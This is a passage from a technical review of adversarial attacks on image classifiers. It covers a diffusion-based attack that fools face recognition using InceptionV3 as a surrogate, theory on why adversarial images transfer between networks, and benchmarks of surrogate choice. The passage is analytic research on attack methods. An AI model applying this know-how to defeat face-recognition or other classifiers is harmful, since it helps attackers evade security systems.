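An edit might alter her eyes enough that the target classifies the image as "Beth", but leave the collar as it was. InceptionV3's probabilities might shift only to 0.58, 0.11 and 0.31. The divergence would be about 0.001 and the loss +0.10, which is worse than the loss of 0 for a perfect copy. An attack that minimizes this loss would move away from this edit, even though it fools the target.

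In practice, pushing an image away from "bow tie" also changes the face, because the diffusion model redraws the whole picture and because skin and hair have some effect on InceptionV3's output. The black-box attack depends on these side effects to change the label the target assigns.

### The target's label still controls the loop

The black-box attack still needs the target. In the loop Wang and colleagues describe, the label check uses the target's output, and they make no exception for the black-box version. Each check is a hard-label query: the attacker submits a picture and learns only the predicted class.

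Wang and colleagues' other descriptions leave some doubt about this. In their pseudocode, they use the same letter for the classifier in the loss and the classifier in the check. Someone following it literally could use InceptionV3 in both places and stop when InceptionV3's label changed. They add to the confusion on their conference poster, where they say the black-box version succeeds on further classifiers because the method doesn't require the target's information.

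The results fit the main text's description better. When the attack adjusted only the diffusion model's weights, it took 11.7 rounds on average against the identity classifier and 26.0 against a classifier that labels faces as male or female. Both experiments used the same surrogate, the same diffusion model and photographs from the same collection. If the attack had stopped based on InceptionV3's label, the two averages should have been about equal.

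The results table doesn't clearly show the number of queries either. According to the text, the "average query" column gives the average number of fine-tuning iterations, or rounds of the loop, for Semantic Transformation. The timings are consistent with this, since one "query" in these rows takes about five or six seconds, which is plausible for generating a face and backpropagating through every step. LatentHSJA, a label-only attack in the same table, makes 1,000 queries in 46 seconds.

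The pseudocode gives a better estimate of the number of queries. Each round includes one label check, or two if the quick 15-step face passes the first. With one more query for the original photograph, an average of 11.7 rounds comes to between 14 and 24 queries per face. That is very few for an attack that uses only labels, but these queries change what the success rate means.

### Why 100% is not a transfer rate

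In a pure transfer attack, the attacker must decide when the image is ready without any response from the target. Wang and colleagues' attacker can instead test the image on the target after every round and keep the first version it misclassifies.

A toy calculation shows how much checking the target can matter. Suppose each round independently has an 8.5% chance of changing the target's label, so success takes just under 12 rounds on average. An attacker who checks after every round and continues until the label changes will succeed on every face, while one who submits the result of 12 unchecked rounds will succeed on about 66% of faces, or fewer if some labels change back. Real rounds are not independent, because the edits build up. Wang and colleagues report no run without the checks, so the attack's pure transfer rate against the identity classifier is unknown.

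The attacker can't simply test images on the surrogate instead of the target. Suya and colleagues followed several transfer attacks on ImageNet classifiers round by round and found that the images fooled the local surrogates almost immediately, while success on the target was still low. More rounds usually helped, but against a target trained to resist attacks, success peaked after about ten rounds even though the loss on the surrogate kept rising. No signal from the surrogate reliably showed the best time to stop, whereas a single label from the target shows whether the current image works.

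Suya and colleagues use the term hybrid attack for a method that combines a surrogate with queries to the target. In most hybrid attacks, either the surrogate gives a query-based search a better starting point or better directions, or the target's answers improve the surrogate. Semantic Transformation uses its queries only to check whether the label has changed. If it hasn't, the loop continues with another gradient from the same unmodified InceptionV3.

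In the survey's taxonomy of access, the attack has interactive queries and label-only feedback. It is harder to classify by data, because InceptionV3 shares no label with the target, but the diffusion model was trained on CelebA-HQ, which also supplied the target's photographs. The attacker therefore has a poorly matched surrogate but a very well matched generator. Someone attacking a private face-recognition system could easily download InceptionV3 but would probably not find a generator trained on the system's own photographs. The survey found no label-only attack that used partly overlapping data, so this combination was at least unusual.

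### Black-box results on identity

The table compares the two versions on the identity task.

| What the attack changes | Guiding classifier | Success rate | FID | Average rounds | Seconds per face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent only | Target | 100% | 37.93 | 7.7 | 37 |
| Latent only | InceptionV3 | 59.18% | 114.99 | 43.2 | 206 |
| Diffusion model's weights only | Target | 99.2% | 36.61 | 5.0 | 31 |
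| Diffusion model's weights only | InceptionV3 | 100% | 96.88 | 11.7 | 67 |
| Both | Target | 99.4% | 36.66 | 5.0 | 31 |
| Both | InceptionV3 | 100% | 94.36 | 11.7 | 65 |

If the attack can adjust the diffusion model's weights, replacing the target with InceptionV3 doesn't lower the success rate, but it more than doubles the number of rounds and makes the pictures much worse. When the attack changed only the weights, FID rose above the clean value of 30.67 by 6 points in the white-box attack and by 66 points in the black-box attack.

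Adjusting only the latent worked much less well, with a success rate of 59.18%. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' statement that their attack achieved almost 100% success in all cases. Their conference abstract makes the weaker claim that the black-box success rate is "up to 100%". The 59.18% can't be a share of 500 faces, since each face would count for 0.2%, but it would fit 290 successes out of 490, for example. If ten other faces had all failed, the rate would be 58%, so the missing faces probably matter little. The maximum number of rounds could matter more, because a higher limit might have turned some failures into successes. The paper doesn't give this limit.

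Wang and colleagues don't explain why the latent-only version fails so often. A generator with fixed weights may keep producing fairly normal faces for a while, leaving InceptionV3's gradient less able to disturb the features that the target uses. The latent-only attack's high FID shows that it still damaged the pictures, perhaps because dozens of rounds pushed the latent too far from ordinary noise.

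### Why the pictures get worse

The white-box edits were small and local, whereas Wang and colleagues observed that the black-box attack tended to change details at random over a larger part of the picture. Their explanation is that InceptionV3 can't efficiently capture the areas that matter most for identity. The findings of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues support this, since the parts of a portrait that most influence InceptionV3's features are mostly outside the face. The edits follow the gradient of a classifier built for other classes, so they look arbitrary to someone who expects changes to the eyes or nose, but they aren't strictly random.

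A useful test would use a target that classifies things InceptionV3 also learned to classify. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that in pictures of cats, for which ImageNet has several classes, the influential areas lay much more on the animal. Wang and colleagues did attack pictures of dogs, using a target that distinguishes cats, dogs and wildlife. For this task they published example images but no success rates or FID scores.

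The stopping rule probably adds to the damage. In the white-box attack, the same classifier supplies the loss and the label check, so a large divergence usually means the loop is about to end. In the black-box attack, InceptionV3's output can change completely while the target still predicts "Anna", so the loop continues and the loss keeps favoring further change. In the collar example, lowering the probability of "bow tie" from 0.60 to 0.10 contributed 1.08 to the divergence, and lowering it to 0.001 would contribute 3.84. An LPIPS distance is usually below 1, which is too small to offset that increase.

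### FID exaggerates the difference

Comparing picture quality by FID unfairly favours the white-box attack. FID is computed from InceptionV3 features that are one linear layer away from the model's logits. The black-box attack is designed to change InceptionV3's outputs as much as possible, so it is also likely to raise FID, even when people would hardly notice the changes. The white-box attack has no such direct connection to FID, because its gradient comes from ResNet-18.

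Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed how much FID can change without a matching change in image quality. They generated 250,000 faces and drew 50,000 samples from them, using weights chosen to minimise FID. The score fell by 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78, but the faces looked no better. When they recomputed the distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, it fell by only 4%. They only selected among existing images, and note that altering the images to attack InceptionV3 directly would have been more powerful. Wang and colleagues' loss alters the images, although it pushes them away from the originals.

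The Kernel Inception Distance is not an independent check, since it normally uses the same features, and the selection experiment distorted it just as much. On the identity task, it rose from 0.006 for the white-box attack to 0.068 for the black-box attack when only the weights changed, but the increase could partly reflect the same bias.

Wang and colleagues describe the black-box faces as unrealistic and unlike the originals, so some of the damage is clearly real, but it is hard to tell from FID how much. A distance based on CLIP features would help, as would the final LPIPS distances, which the attack computes but the paper doesn't report.

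### Many black-box successes are fragile

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the black-box faces made by adjusting both the latent and the weights still fooled the target after ordinary image processing. JPEG compression restored the correct label for 32.8% of the attacked faces and caused no errors on untouched photographs. Defocus blur restored it for 21.8% and a brightness change for 5.8%. After Gaussian blur, the target identified 14.6% of the attacked faces correctly, but this result is less informative because the blur alone made it misidentify almost half of the untouched photographs.

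Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that most of their changes survive such processing, but an attacker could still lose about a third of the successes if a website compresses the uploaded images. This is likely because the loop stops as soon as the label changes, which may leave the image just past the boundary between two people. Running more rounds after the first success might make the change more likely to survive, but would also distort the face further.

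### Black-box results on gender

Against the male-or-female classifier, the black-box version succeeded more often than the white-box version.

| What the attack changes | Guiding classifier | Success rate | FID | Kernel Inception Distance | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent only | Target | 76.3% | 115.58 | 0.051 | 30.6 |
| Diffusion model's weights only | Target | 78.2% | 102.29 | 0.024 | 16.2 |
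| Diffusion model's weights only | InceptionV3 | 96.8% | 226.81 | 0.116 | 26.0 |
| Both | Target | 78.2% | 98.19 | 0.023 | 16.1 |
| Both | InceptionV3 | 97.4% | 235.45 | 0.119 | 26.0 |

Wang and colleagues give no result for a black-box attack on the latent alone. The white-box figure of 76.3% also can't be a share of exactly 500 faces.

InceptionV3 plausibly helps by avoiding the near-zero gradients of a very confident target, since its gradient is unlikely to provide better information about gender than the gender classifier's own. InceptionV3 has no class that fits a portrait well, so its probabilities are probably less extreme and its gradient stays large enough to keep changing the picture. The target outputs "male" or "female" however damaged the face becomes, and the check after every round detects when its label changes. An FID above 220 suggests that the damage was severe, even allowing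 for the measure's bias.

An attack can succeed on this task without such distortion. LatentHSJA succeeded on all faces with an FID of 28.64, using 1,000 label queries per face. The attribute-editing attack of Joshi and colleagues succeeded on 34.2% of faces when it could change only age, with an FID of 72.99. LatentHSJA's FID is slightly lower than the 30.67 between untouched photographs, so that baseline is not a strict minimum, and subtracting it from other scores only roughly measures the damage.

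The gender results also help separate the effect of the surrogate from that of a long run. When only the weights changed, the white-box attack on gender ran for 16 rounds on average and reached an FID of 102. The black-box attack on identity ran for 12 rounds and reached 97. Guidance from the target therefore didn't keep the pictures intact in a long attack. But the Kernel Inception Distance was almost three times as high for the black-box attack (0.068 against 0.024), so the length of the run probably explains only part of the damage.

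## Why an image that fools one classifier may fool another

Pure transfer attacks often succeed without the label checks that Wang and colleagues' black-box attack relies on. This success needs explaining, because two classifiers could misclassify a large image in a vast number of unrelated ways.

### Two linear classifiers

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the image as a list of numbers, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The sign of the score determines the class. If $w$ has length 1, the absolute value of the score for a correctly labelled image is its margin, the distance from the image to the decision boundary where the label changes. The gradient of the score with respect to the image is $w$ at every image.

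An attacker who knows the surrogate's weights $w_s$ moves the image a distance $\epsilon$ directly towards the surrogate's boundary. This lowers the surrogate's margin by $\epsilon$ and the target's margin by

$$\epsilon\, w_s \cdot w_t = \epsilon \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two weight vectors. If the target's margin is 0.5 and $\epsilon$ is 1, the image fools the target only if $\cos\theta$ is above 0.5, which means an angle under 60 degrees. At 90 degrees the target's margin stays the same, and at wider angles the attack increases it.

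A longer step can make up for a larger angle. The step length needed is the margin divided by $\cos\theta$, so a margin of 0.5 requires a step of 1 at 60 degrees, 2.9 at 80 degrees and 29 at 89 degrees.

The cosine between two random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ and is equally likely to be positive or negative. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, that magnitude is about 0.0023. Even if the sign favours the attacker, crossing a margin of 0.5 would take a step of about 222, which would ruin the picture. If attacks transfer with much smaller steps, the two classifiers must have something in common.

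### Angles between real networks

In a deep network, the gradient of the loss at a given image plays the same role for small steps, and anyone who has both networks can measure the angle between their gradients. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) did this for five ImageNet classifiers in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* and found cosines close to 0, which means the gradients were almost perpendicular. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured an average cosine of 0.141, or an angle of about 82 degrees, between the gradients of a ResNet18 and a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10.

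These values are low but can still be far above chance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the typical size for random directions is 0.018, and 0.141 is about eight times that. Even 0.02, which counts as "close to 0", would be about nine times the chance level for a 256-by-256 image.

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that images transfer because different networks learn similar weights, much as in the linear example. Liu and colleagues conclude that this explanation fails for ImageNet networks, because the untargeted images they tested usually transferred even though the networks' gradients were nearly perpendicular.

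Long steps partly explain why the images transferred. The images that transferred differed from the originals by about 23 brightness levels out of 255 (as a root mean square), compared with one level in the panda attack. When Liu and colleagues kept the difference below 2 levels, the images still fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly. The linear example predicts this, because a short step along the surrogate's gradient can cross the surrogate's boundary while barely moving towards the target's.

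### Decision boundaries that lie close together

The gradient gives only the slope at one point, so it can be a poor guide to where the boundary lies. Suppose two loss surfaces have the same broad slope of 1, but one also has a ripple 0.01 high that repeats every 0.01 units. The ripple's slope reaches 6.3, so it dominates the gradient, but it moves the boundary by at most about 0.01. Two networks could therefore have very different gradients at most points and still change their labels in nearly the same places.

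Liu and colleagues saw something like this when they tested a photograph of an anemone fish. They added varying amounts of VGG-16's gradient and of a random perpendicular direction to the image, and mapped the label each of the five networks gave every combination. The regions where the networks labelled the fish correctly had closely matching outlines, and were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. The first wrong label along that gradient was "orange" for all three ResNets. Because this is only one photograph, it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

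In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) compared the decision boundaries of pairs of models, using the whole test set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They moved from each digit towards an adversarial image, the nearest digit from another class, and a random input, and measured how far they could go in each direction before each model changed its label. For most pairs, the two models' boundaries were closer to each other than to the digit in all three directions.

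For two neural networks, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 units from the image in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32. An attack that moves the image 5 units will usually cross both. The gap grew to 0.63 when the target's training included adversarial images, but that is still too small to stop such an attack. The main exception was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, which produced much larger gaps in the adversarial direction when it served as the surrogate.

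Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many mutually perpendicular directions fool a classifier. Suppose a step along the gradient would raise the loss five times as much as the attack needs. A step of the same length in another direction is then enough if its cosine with the gradient is at least 0.2. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so there can be up to $1/0.2^2 = 25$ such directions.

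A search using steps of length 5 found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate, a small fully connected network, and 25 of these also fooled the target, a deeper one. Random combinations of the directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. For two convolutional networks, the type more common in image recognition, the search found only 15 directions, of which about 2 also fooled the target. Random combinations still fooled the target 63% of the time.

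### Features that both classifiers learned

Separately trained networks probably end up with nearby boundaries and shared directions partly because of their training data. Networks that learn the same task may rely on the same patterns, including some that predict the label well but can be reversed by a small change. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of networks to resist transfer, calls these easily reversed patterns "non-robust features", a term it credits to Ilyas and colleagues (2019). An attack that reverses such a pattern should affect every classifier that relies on it.

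Tramèr and colleagues tested the role of the data with an attack that uses no classifier. They averaged all the handwritten 3s and, separately, all the 7s, then shifted each digit by 4 units in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. Some of the altered digits show a faint trace of the other digit, but the correct label is still obvious.

| Classifier | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
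|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The linear and quadratic classifiers that made little use of this direction also had low accuracy, so a classifier of either kind can hardly be accurate without being vulnerable. The convolutional network was less vulnerable, which suggests that it relied more on other features.

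Changing how the surrogate is trained also changes its gradients. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18 surrogates on altered versions of CIFAR-10 and compared them with a normally trained VGG16. Masking out part of each picture lowered the average cosine between the two networks' gradients from 0.141 to 0.103. Pasting patches from one picture into another and mixing the labels to match lowered it to 0.036. Label smoothing, which changes only the labels by moving some probability from the correct one to the others, lowered it to 0.047. The labels therefore seem to strongly affect the gradient, even among networks that use the same ten classes.

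If shared fragile features cause transfer, training networks to use different ones should reduce it. The DVERGE method does this by training each network in a group on images that carry fragile features generated against another member. In the comparisons in *TRS*, only DVERGE and one other method produced low transfer within the group. This supports the explanation, but not conclusively, because DVERGE resembles training on adversarial images and so also makes each network harder to fool in general.

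### Adversarial images that do not transfer

Two accurate but fragile classifiers don't always share their weaknesses, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with a counterexample. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial images transferred between them. They then added a mark to each image by giving two central pixels opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s, allowing negative pixel values for this purpose. A linear classifier can't use the mark, because neither pixel's value alone indicates the digit. A quadratic classifier can multiply the two values and identify the digit from the sign of the product.

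After training on the marked digits, both classifiers were still easy to fool. An ordinary gradient attack fooled only the linear one, and changing the sign pattern of the two pixels fooled only the quadratic one, so an attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both. The dataset is artificial, but it shows that two accurate classifiers can be fragile without sharing a weakness. InceptionV3's reliance on collars and hats in portraits may be a milder case of this.

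Some adversarial images fail to transfer even between networks that share many weaknesses. The same researchers also attacked the fully connected network by searching only the region around an image where the network behaves exactly linearly. This attack fooled the surrogate on 93% of test digits, but only 17% of the resulting images transferred, compared with 95% of those made with a simple gradient step. Liu and colleagues found a possible reason in their map of the anemone fish, where VGG-16 had a small hole of wrong answers inside its correct region. The other networks had no such hole, so an attack that ended there would fool only VGG-16. Fooling the surrogate is therefore weak evidence that an attack has found a shared feature.

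### A lower bound on transfer

*TRS* gives a theorem on how often a targeted attack must transfer. In the theorem, an attack transfers only if both classifiers label the original image correctly and both give the altered image the attacker's chosen label. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, describe a more common measure, which is the percentage of images that fool the target among those that fool the surrogate. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 photographs, 600 of them fool the surrogate, and 300 of those 600 also fool the target. The survey's measure is then 50%, while the theorem's is at most 30%.

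For a surrogate $F$, a target $G$ and changes of length at most $\epsilon$, the bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \geq (1-\alpha) - (\eta_F + \eta_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha) + c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G + \epsilon} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\epsilon}\sqrt{2 - 2S}$$

- $\alpha$ is the highest share of images on which the attack fails against the surrogate.
- $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the two classifiers' error rates on unaltered images.
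- $S$ is the lowest cosine between the two loss gradients, over every possible image and label.
- $c_F$ and $c_G$ are distances along each classifier's gradient of the loss for the chosen label. Negative values mean downhill, towards that label.

With $x'$ for the altered image, $y_t$ for the chosen label and $\ell$ for the loss, the two distances are

$$c_F = \max_x \frac{\min_y \ell_F(x', y) - \ell_F(x, y_t) + \beta\epsilon^2/2}{\lVert\nabla_x \ell_F(x, y_t)\rVert}, \qquad c_G = \min_x \frac{\min_y \ell_G(x', y) - \ell_G(x, y_t) - \beta\epsilon^2/2}{\lVert\nabla_x \ell_G(x, y_t)\rVert}$$

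The numerator compares the lowest loss of any label on the altered image with the chosen label's loss on the original. Dividing by the length of the gradient turns this difference into a distance. The constant $\beta$ limits how much the gradient can change per unit of distance, so a smoother classifier has a smaller $\beta$. The term $\beta\epsilon^2/2$ allows for curvature.

Suppose that the attack always fools the surrogate ($\alpha = 0$), that the two error rates add up to 0.1, and that $c_F = -0.9\epsilon$ and $c_G = -0.2\epsilon$. Every altered image has then moved at least $0.9\epsilon$ down the surrogate's slope, and moving $0.2\epsilon$ down the target's slope is always enough to produce the chosen label. The bound becomes

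$$1 - 0.1 - \frac{0.1}{0.8} - \frac{1}{0.8}\sqrt{2-2S} = 0.775 - 1.25\sqrt{2 - 2S}$$

This guarantees transfer for about 60% of images at a cosine of 0.99 and 22% at 0.90. Below about 0.81, it guarantees nothing.

The square root arises because two unit vectors with cosine $S$ differ by a vector of length $\sqrt{2-2S}$. An image's movement down the target's slope is therefore at most $\epsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$ less than its movement down the surrogate's. At a cosine of 0.90, this shortfall is at most $0.45\epsilon$, so every image in the example moves at least $0.45\epsilon$ down the target's slope. That is more than twice the movement required, so at least 90% of images must transfer. The theorem guarantees only 22% because the last step of its proof applies Markov's inequality, which uses only the average movement. Without that step, the 90% guarantee in this example would hold down to a cosine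 of about 0.76.

The bound also guarantees nothing when the surrogate and the target are the same network, even though every attack that succeeds on one then succeeds on the other. The bound is positive only when $c_F$ is lower than $c_G$. With identical networks, $c_F$ is the maximum of a quantity with the curvature term added, and $c_G$ is the minimum of the same quantity with that term subtracted, so $c_F$ can't be lower.

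### Measured cosines and the role of smoothness

The average cosine of 0.141 between the ResNet18 and the VGG16 is far below the 0.81 needed in the example. The theorem uses the lowest cosine over all inputs, including meaningless noise, so its value can't be higher than the average. Zhang and colleagues restrict the minimum to images from the data distribution and measure curvature only there, which makes the requirement more reasonable. But the requirement still depends on a minimum, and with a limit of 8 brightness levels, their attack reached the chosen label on about a third of images for this pair. The theorem identifies quantities that should matter, but it doesn't predict the success rate of a real attack.

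*TRS* also gives an upper bound for targeted attacks with small steps:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \leq \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{(1+\overline{S})/2}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the average losses on unaltered images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either classifier assigns to the chosen label before the attack, $B$ is the greatest length of either gradient, and $\overline{S}$ is the highest cosine. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive. If the average losses add up to 0.2, $\ell_{\min}$ is 4, $\epsilon B$ is 1 and $\beta\epsilon^2$ is 0.2, the limit is 9.6% when $\overline{S}$ is 0 and 11.1% when $\overline{S}$ is 1. In this example, the small step keeps transfer low, and the angle between the gradients has little effect.

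Greater smoothness tightens both bounds. As the ripple example shows, when gradients change quickly from point to point, their angle at the original image is a poor guide to what happens further away, so perpendicular gradients don't guarantee low transfer unless the networks are also smooth.

To test this, *TRS* trained groups of small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and attacked each group as a whole, with full access to its gradients. The attack could change each pixel by at most about 2.5 brightness levels. When training only pushed the members' gradients towards right angles to each other, the group got none of the attacked images right. When training also smoothed each network around the training images, the group got 50.5% right. This fits the theory, but smoothing also makes a single network harder to fool, so lower transfer can't explain the whole gain.

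Zhang and colleagues give more direct evidence. They compared many surrogates on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, and found that transfer success correlated with both gradient similarity (0.59 to 0.92, depending on the target and the limit) and smoothness (0.41 to 0.77). On CIFAR-10, raising the limit from 4 to 16 brightness levels strengthened the correlation with smoothness and weakened the one with similarity. For the VGG16 target, the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.61 to 0.77, while the one with similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.82. This makes sense if the gradient at the original image is a better guide for short steps than for long ones. Improving one property can also worsen the other, as happens when the surrogate is trained against small attacks.

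### Different classes and semantic edits

The theorem compares the gradients of two losses for the same label, so it needs two classifiers with the same classes. InceptionV3 has no loss for "Anna", so $S$ is undefined for InceptionV3 and a face recogniser. The linear example allows any attack loss. To first order, the target's margin falls by the length of the step times the cosine of the angle between the attack's direction and the direction that lowers the margin fastest.

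Adversarial images can transfer between classifiers with different classes. Liu and colleagues sent theirs to Clarifai, a commercial service with its own labels, and judged by eye that most of the untargeted ones fooled it. Clarifai labelled one image of a viaduct, altered so that ImageNet classifiers would call it a "window screen", as "window" and "wall". But Clarifai's labels mostly describe the same everyday things as ImageNet's, so the two kinds of classifier probably rely on many of the same features. There is less reason to expect this of an ImageNet classifier and a face recogniser.

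The assumption of a short step is also less reliable for semantic edits. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 256-by-256 image by 8 brightness levels is a step of length 14. Changing a quarter of the values by 50 levels, as a new hair colour might, is a step of length 43. The curvature term grows with the square of the length, so it is about ten times as large for the hair colour change, which weakens any guarantee based on the gradient at the original photograph.

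A generative model also changes the angle between the two classifiers' gradients, because the attacker follows the gradient with respect to the latent instead of the pixels. Suppose the pixel gradients are $(0.2, 0.98, 0)$ and $(0.2, 0, 0.98)$, with a cosine of 0.04. If the generator can change the image only in the first direction, the other two components have no effect and the cosine becomes 1. A generator that produces only plausible faces might raise the cosine by removing noise that affects just one classifier. It could also lower the cosine if both classifiers are vulnerable to a pattern that the generator can't produce.

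### A bound based on realistic images

An appendix to *TRS* replaces the limit on length with a limit on how far the altered images, as a group, differ from ordinary ones. This limit seems better suited to semantic attacks. The appendix measures the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of images. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if some test can separate them perfectly.

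Suppose this distance is at most $\rho$, each classifier has an error rate of at most $e$ on ordinary images, and the attack fails on the surrogate with probability at most $\delta$. The two classifiers disagree on at most $2e$ of ordinary images, because at least one must be wrong whenever they disagree. Moving to the altered images can raise this by at most $\rho$. For two-class classifiers, the attack must therefore fool the target with probability at least

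$$1 - \delta - 2e - \rho$$

With $e = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.2$, that would be at least 60%. The bound uses neither gradients nor pixel distances.

No attack that preserves the true label can have those values. The surrogate misclassifies at most 5% of ordinary images but at least 90% of the altered ones, so the total variation distance must be at least 0.85. The guarantee is then at most $1 - 0.1 - 0.1 - 0.85 = -0.05$, which is vacuous. In general, $\rho$ must be at least $1 - \delta - e$, so the guarantee can never exceed $-e$.

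A low FID doesn't avoid this problem. Two sets of images can match on the means and covariances used to compute FID and still be easy to separate with another test, for example one that detects a faint trace the generator leaves in every image.

The bound can be positive if the edit changes the true label. An attack that turned each photograph of Anna into a convincing photograph of Beth could produce an ordinary set of portraits, with $\rho$ close to 0 if both women were equally common in the data. Two accurate classifiers would both correctly label these portraits "Beth", but scoring them against the original label would count almost every one as a successful transfer.

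## Which surrogates work, and for which targets

Attackers who can't query the target can still choose the surrogate and how to use its gradient. Most benchmarks of these choices use ImageNet classifiers and limit how much each pixel can change, so their success rates don't carry over directly to edited portraits. But they show which surrogates produce images that fool many other networks. InceptionV3 is a weak surrogate even when the targets share its labels.

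### One surrogate, several methods

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues mostly used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They changed each colour value in 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs by at most 16 brightness levels and tested the altered photographs on other networks. The targets included convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, and vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and relate every patch to the others.

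I-FGSM applies the fast gradient sign method repeatedly in small steps. GRA (Gradient Relevance Attack) corrects each gradient with an average over nearby images and makes smaller changes where the gradient's sign flips between steps. OPS, the strongest method in the benchmark, collects gradients over many random transformations and perturbations of the image.

| Classifier tested | Single-step FGSM | I-FGSM | GRA | OPS |
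|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 54.6% | 36.5% | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| InceptionV3 (convolutional) | 32.8% | 17.7% | 81.9% | 98.7% |
| Swin (transformer) | 19.4% | 15.7% | 70.9% | 96.3% |
| ViT (transformer) | 11.9% | 7.5% | 46.3% | 90.6% |

I-FGSM fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, almost every time, but it transfers worse than a single-step attack that fools ResNet-50 only half the time. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute this to the extra steps overfitting to peculiarities of the surrogate. GRA's success rate is two percentage points lower than I-FGSM's on ResNet-50 but 64 points higher on InceptionV3.

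A low transfer rate can therefore be due to the method rather than the surrogate. The better methods also tend to take more computing time because they compute several gradients per step, and the benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the computing time.

### InceptionV3 compared with other surrogates

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) kept the attack method fixed and varied the surrogate, using each of ten ImageNet classifiers to attack the other nine. All ten classified the 5,000 original photographs correctly, so every error on an altered photograph counts as a successful attack.

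The experiments used both plain I-FGSM and a stronger combination that adds random noise to the image, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and carries momentum from one step to the next. The table gives average success rates on the nine other networks, with the perturbation limited to 8 or 16 brightness levels.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM, limit 8 | Combination, limit 8 | Combination, limit 16 |
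|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (transformer) | 9.7% | 67.3% | 86.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 11.7% | 66.4% | 81.1% |
| BEiT-B (transformer) | 10.4% | 66.3% | 85.9% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 12.2% | 64.3% | 84.7% |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 9.7% | 63.4% | 79.3% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 5.2% | 54.8% | 72.3% |
| Mixer-B (neither type) | 5.6% | 53.4% | 78.0% |
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 8.8% | 51.7% | 74.1% |
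| EfficientNetV2-M (convolutional) | 4.5% | 47.0% | 65.2% |
| InceptionV3 (convolutional) | 6.3% | 41.4% | 65.1% |

With the combination, InceptionV3 is the weakest surrogate at both limits, though only narrowly at the larger one. The comparison is slightly unfair because each surrogate is tested on the nine networks other than itself, so the targets differ. Li and colleagues also attacked the same 15 further networks with every surrogate. InceptionV3 was again the weakest, leaving those targets with 69.7% accuracy, compared with 52.4% for ResNet-50 and 42.1% for ViT-B.

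Li and colleagues don't explain why InceptionV3 does so badly. Label smoothing may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation. It is part of InceptionV3's original training recipe, and it made a CIFAR-10 surrogate's gradients less like the target's, as the previous section described. But the standard ConvNeXt recipe also includes label smoothing, and ConvNeXt-B is among the best surrogates here.

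Li and colleagues recommend transformers as surrogates, but the advantage depends on the target. They compared ResNet-50 and ViT-B using SGM, a method that sends more of the gradient through skip connections, which carry a signal past some of a network's layers. Images made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate fooled InceptionV3 92% of the time and VGG-19 97%. Those made with ViT-B fooled the same two targets 64% and 72% of the time, but did better than ResNet-50's on every transformer. ViT-B's lowest success rate on any target was 63%, compared with 52% for ResNet-50, so it is the safer choice for an attacker who knows nothing about the target's architecture.

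Transfer between ViT-B and ResNet-50 is also lopsided. Images made with ViT-B as the surrogate fooled ResNet-50 70% of the time, but those made with ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B only 52% of the time. The angle between two networks' gradients at a given image is the same whichever one is the surrogate, so that angle alone can't explain the difference.

A surrogate's architecture doesn't fully determine how well it works, either. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but were trained differently. One attack built for transformers succeeded 64% of the time with ViT-B as the surrogate, 75% with BEiT-B and 81% with DeiT-B.

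### Surrogates trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training trains a network on altered images with their correct labels. For each image, the procedure searches for the change within a set limit that most increases the loss, then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image. This limit, often called the budget, determines how much resistance the network acquires.

Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained surrogates with a range of budgets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. As the budget grew, transfer first improved and then declined. They explain this by a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity, the two properties from the previous section. Adversarial training increases smoothness but reduces gradient similarity, and the gain outweighs the loss only when the budget is small.

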